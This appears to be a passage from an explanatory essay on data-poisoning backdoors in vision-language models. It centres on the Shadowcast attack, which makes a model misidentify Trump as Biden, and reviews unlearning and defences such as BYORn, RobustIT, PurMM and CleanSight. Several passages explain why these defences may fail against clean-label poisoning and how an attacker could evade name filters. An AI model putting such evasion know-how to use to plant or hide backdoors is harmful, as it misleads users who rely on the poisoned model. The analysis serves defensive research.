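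### Forgetting that causes hallucinations

If a model stops giving one answer, it has to give another, which may also be false. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on text models that invent software packages, reports from earlier research that aggressive unlearning damages a model's general ability, while after cautious unlearning the model can still replace the old answers with new fabrications. One remedy is to teach the model a safe fallback, such as "I'm not sure".

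Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, measured the problem using images. They used several methods to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget some of a set of ten people but still recognize the rest. The table shows the results when they asked for the name of the person in the picture, and the share of answers that were completely irrelevant to the image.

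| Method | Did not name people to be forgotten | Correctly named the others | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.3% | 80.6% | 3.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SimNPO | 95.0% | 4.6% | 100.0% |
| SAUCE | 93.7% | 70.6% | 20.7% |
| HFRU, first stage only | 99.7% | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| HFRU, both stages | 99.7% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, SAUCE switches off internal features associated with the concept, and HFRU is Jia and colleagues' own method. Unlearning evidently can cause hallucinations, but it doesn't always. With five of the eight existing methods they tried, the model gave irrelevant answers about faces at most 1% of the time, although after gradient ascent, one of the five, it could no longer name anyone. When the task was to forget an object category, the rate was at most 0.75% with all eight.

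These rates depend on a loose measure. Qwen3-8B, which judged the answers, is a text-only model, so it could not process the image and presumably relied on a written label. An answer also had to be completely irrelevant to count, so a judge might accept a wrong name for a face as relevant, even though that is the error in Shadowcast.

HFRU trains only the vision encoder and keeps the language model frozen. In its first stage, Jia and colleagues take the model's own caption of a picture of a dog, for example, replace "dog" with another concept such as "rabbit", and train on the result. The high rate of irrelevant answers is not surprising, since the captions are openly mislabelled, but it does show that false captions can cause false reports through changes to the encoder alone. Shadowcast's experiments froze the encoder instead, so the same kind of error can arise in different parts of a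 model.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. An answer loses points for naming the forgotten concept and gains them for a correct broader term, such as "animal" for a dog. Suppose that the five answers are "dog", "dog", "animal", "animal" and "rabbit", and that the penalty and the reward are one point each. The adjusted score of an answer is

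(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

With the penalty alone, "dog" gets about −1.22, while "animal" and "rabbit" both get +0.82, so training encourages the hallucination as strongly as the acceptable answer. With the reward added, "dog" gets −1.12, "animal" +1.12 and "rabbit" 0, so training encourages only the harmless broader term.

A low attack success rate is not enough to show that RejectShield has cured a model. Under Shadowcast's scoring, a defended model that called Trump by a third politician's name would appear cured. Researchers would have to count all wrong names, and preferably also true but vague answers such as "a man in a suit".

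Jia and colleagues also found that, after gradient ascent, the model never named the forgotten people in answer to an open question, but still said yes 94.7% of the time when asked directly whether a picture showed one of them. They take this as a sign that the encoder still recognizes the face. But the model also said yes to 97.3% of the corresponding questions about the people it was supposed to remember, so a habit of saying yes would explain both figures. Asking about the same photographs with wrong names would distinguish recognition from this habit. Anyone testing a defence against Shadowcast should likewise ask "Is this Joe Biden?" about photographs of Trump and of strangers.

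### Defences that look for signs of poisoning

Several other defences assume that poisoned data look unusual in some way, which may not be true of clean-label pairs. *BYORn* (ICML 2026) is based on the observation that poisoned answers are often implausible given the image and the question. During fine-tuning, it uses a pretrained model to identify such answers and replaces them with answers the model generates. The paper reports more robustness to backdoor attacks, including attacks designed to get around the method, with no loss on clean tasks.

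Shadowcast's captions fit their images for a human viewer but may not for the model. If Xu and colleagues' explanation is right, the model should rate a caption naming Biden as implausible for an altered photograph. The defence might then flag the planted pair because of the same alteration that hides it from people. If the photographs were unaltered, there would be no mismatch to detect.

The signal could still be weak. Suppose that a caption has 40 tokens, two of which spell Biden's name, and that the model gives each of those two a probability of 0.9 on an ordinary photograph and 0.02 on an altered one. The average log probability per token falls by

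2 × ln(0.9 / 0.02) / 40 ≈ 0.19

which could disappear in the normal variation between captions. A typical backdoor answer, such as an unrelated sentence stamped onto every poisoned example, is improbable almost from beginning to end. A defence that scored individual words or names would have a better chance, but it might also reject legitimate new facts, such as the name of a user's cat.

Plausibility scores could help test the explanation even if they were too noisy for a defence. A researcher could fine-tune one model on the planted pairs that the pretrained model scores as least plausible and another on the same number that it scores as most plausible. If the attack depends on a feature mismatch, the first model should make many more errors. However, improbable captions also produce larger weight updates and may be memorized more strongly, which could account for some of the difference.

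Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, target a different sign, the model's tendency to overfit to a fixed trigger. Their method, RobustIT, fine-tunes only the adapter between image and language and the word embeddings, and adds two constraints. One penalizes

‖H(x) − H(x′)‖²

where H is the adapter's output, x the training image and x′ a copy with slightly different colours or flipped left to right. A similar penalty applies to the text, with some words dropped or replaced by synonyms. The other constraint suppresses channels in the adapter that respond abnormally strongly, which Xun and colleagues associate with triggers. In tests on the model Otter against seven backdoor attacks, they report that success fell by more than 99%, to almost zero, for less than 15% additional training cost.

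That is about the same reduction as RejectShield's best result. Xun and colleagues also describe their method as preventing memorization, but they use the word for a superficial link between a trigger and a response. When the trigger is a patch that always has the same shape and colour, small changes to it break the link. Biden's face is still recognizable after a flip or a change of colour, and the varied photographs already give the model many versions of it. The first constraint might disturb Shadowcast's perturbations, but random resizing and cropping during training did not stop that attack. There is little reason to expect RobustIT to prevent a model from memorizing a concept that it learns from genuine visual features.

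Defences that purify the image at test time depend even more on a trigger. In *PurMM*, presented at AAAI 2026, Jiang, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 10% of the images had a black square at the centre, one-sixteenth of the image's width and height. The poisoned models concentrated their attention on the square, particularly in the deeper layers. PurMM finds the visual tokens that attract abnormal attention, sets them to zero and has the model answer again. Jiang and colleagues report that this often restores the right answer.

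*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* uses a related method called CleanSight, which compares the model's attention to the image with its attention to the prompt. It removes the visual tokens that receive the most attention only when the ratio is far outside the range for clean images. The researchers found that pixel cleaning barely helps, but they had poisoned half of their 3,000 fine-tuning examples, an unusually high share compared with Shadowcast's 1.4%.

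A photograph of Trump given to a Shadowcast model contains no patch to remove. Its most important tokens are probably those for his face, and deleting them would stop the model from misidentifying him as Biden but also from recognizing him as Trump. We therefore can't tell from a defence's success against a black square whether it would work against a memorized concept.

### Balancing and deduplicating the data

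The simplest defence would be to change how often the concept appears in the fine-tuning data before training begins. Ho and colleagues mention "training practices that mitigate memorization pressure" as an implication of their diagnosis, but they name none in their summary. The evidence here for balancing or deduplicating the data is indirect.

Removing duplicates should reduce verbatim memorization, but it would be less effective against a concept that recurs across different pictures and captions. Shadowcast's 50 pairs used different photographs with separately written captions, so a filter for exact copies would keep all of them. A search for similar wording might catch some of the stock phrases introduced by rephrasing. But reducing caption repetition can also help a model learn the concept, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where varied photographs of a person helped the model apply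 the name to new photographs.

Limiting the number of examples per concept addresses the problem more directly. If a defender kept at most ten captions naming any one person, only ten of Shadowcast's 50 pairs would remain, compared with the 30 that gave a success rate above 60%. Limiting the concept's share of the data would be less reliable if the attack depends on the absolute number of planted examples, as text backdoors did. Either limit requires someone to decide what counts as one concept, and an attacker could evade a search for names by writing "the current U.S. president". The limit might also remove the examples that made fine-tuning worthwhile for a clinic or a company.

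A fine-tuning dataset with balanced classes can still cause hallucinations. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, yet LLaVA fine-tuned on it called Arctic foxes dogs. The problem comes from the difference between the training data and the pictures the model later receives, so adding varied examples from outside the narrow task may help more than evening out the classes inside it.

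As an experiment, balancing can't separate memorization from a raised prior, because it reduces both. Correcting only the prior would be more informative. If a concept appears in a share f of the training images and a share q of the images in use, a researcher can leave the data alone and subtract

log [f / (1 − f)] − log [q / (1 − q)]

from the finished model's score (in log-odds) for reporting the concept. For umbrellas in half of the training images and 1% of the later ones, the correction is about 4.6. It would lower the probability of an umbrella in the blurry image described earlier from 9% back to 0.1%.

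A constant correction applies equally to every picture. If it removed most of the false umbrellas while the model still reported the clearly visible ones, a raised prior would be enough to explain the errors. If the model kept reporting false umbrellas on rainy streets, and a correction large enough to stop this also made it miss real ones, it must have learned to treat the scene itself as evidence of an umbrella. That would be closer to what Ho and colleagues mean by over-memorization, and lowering the word's overall probability would not fix it.
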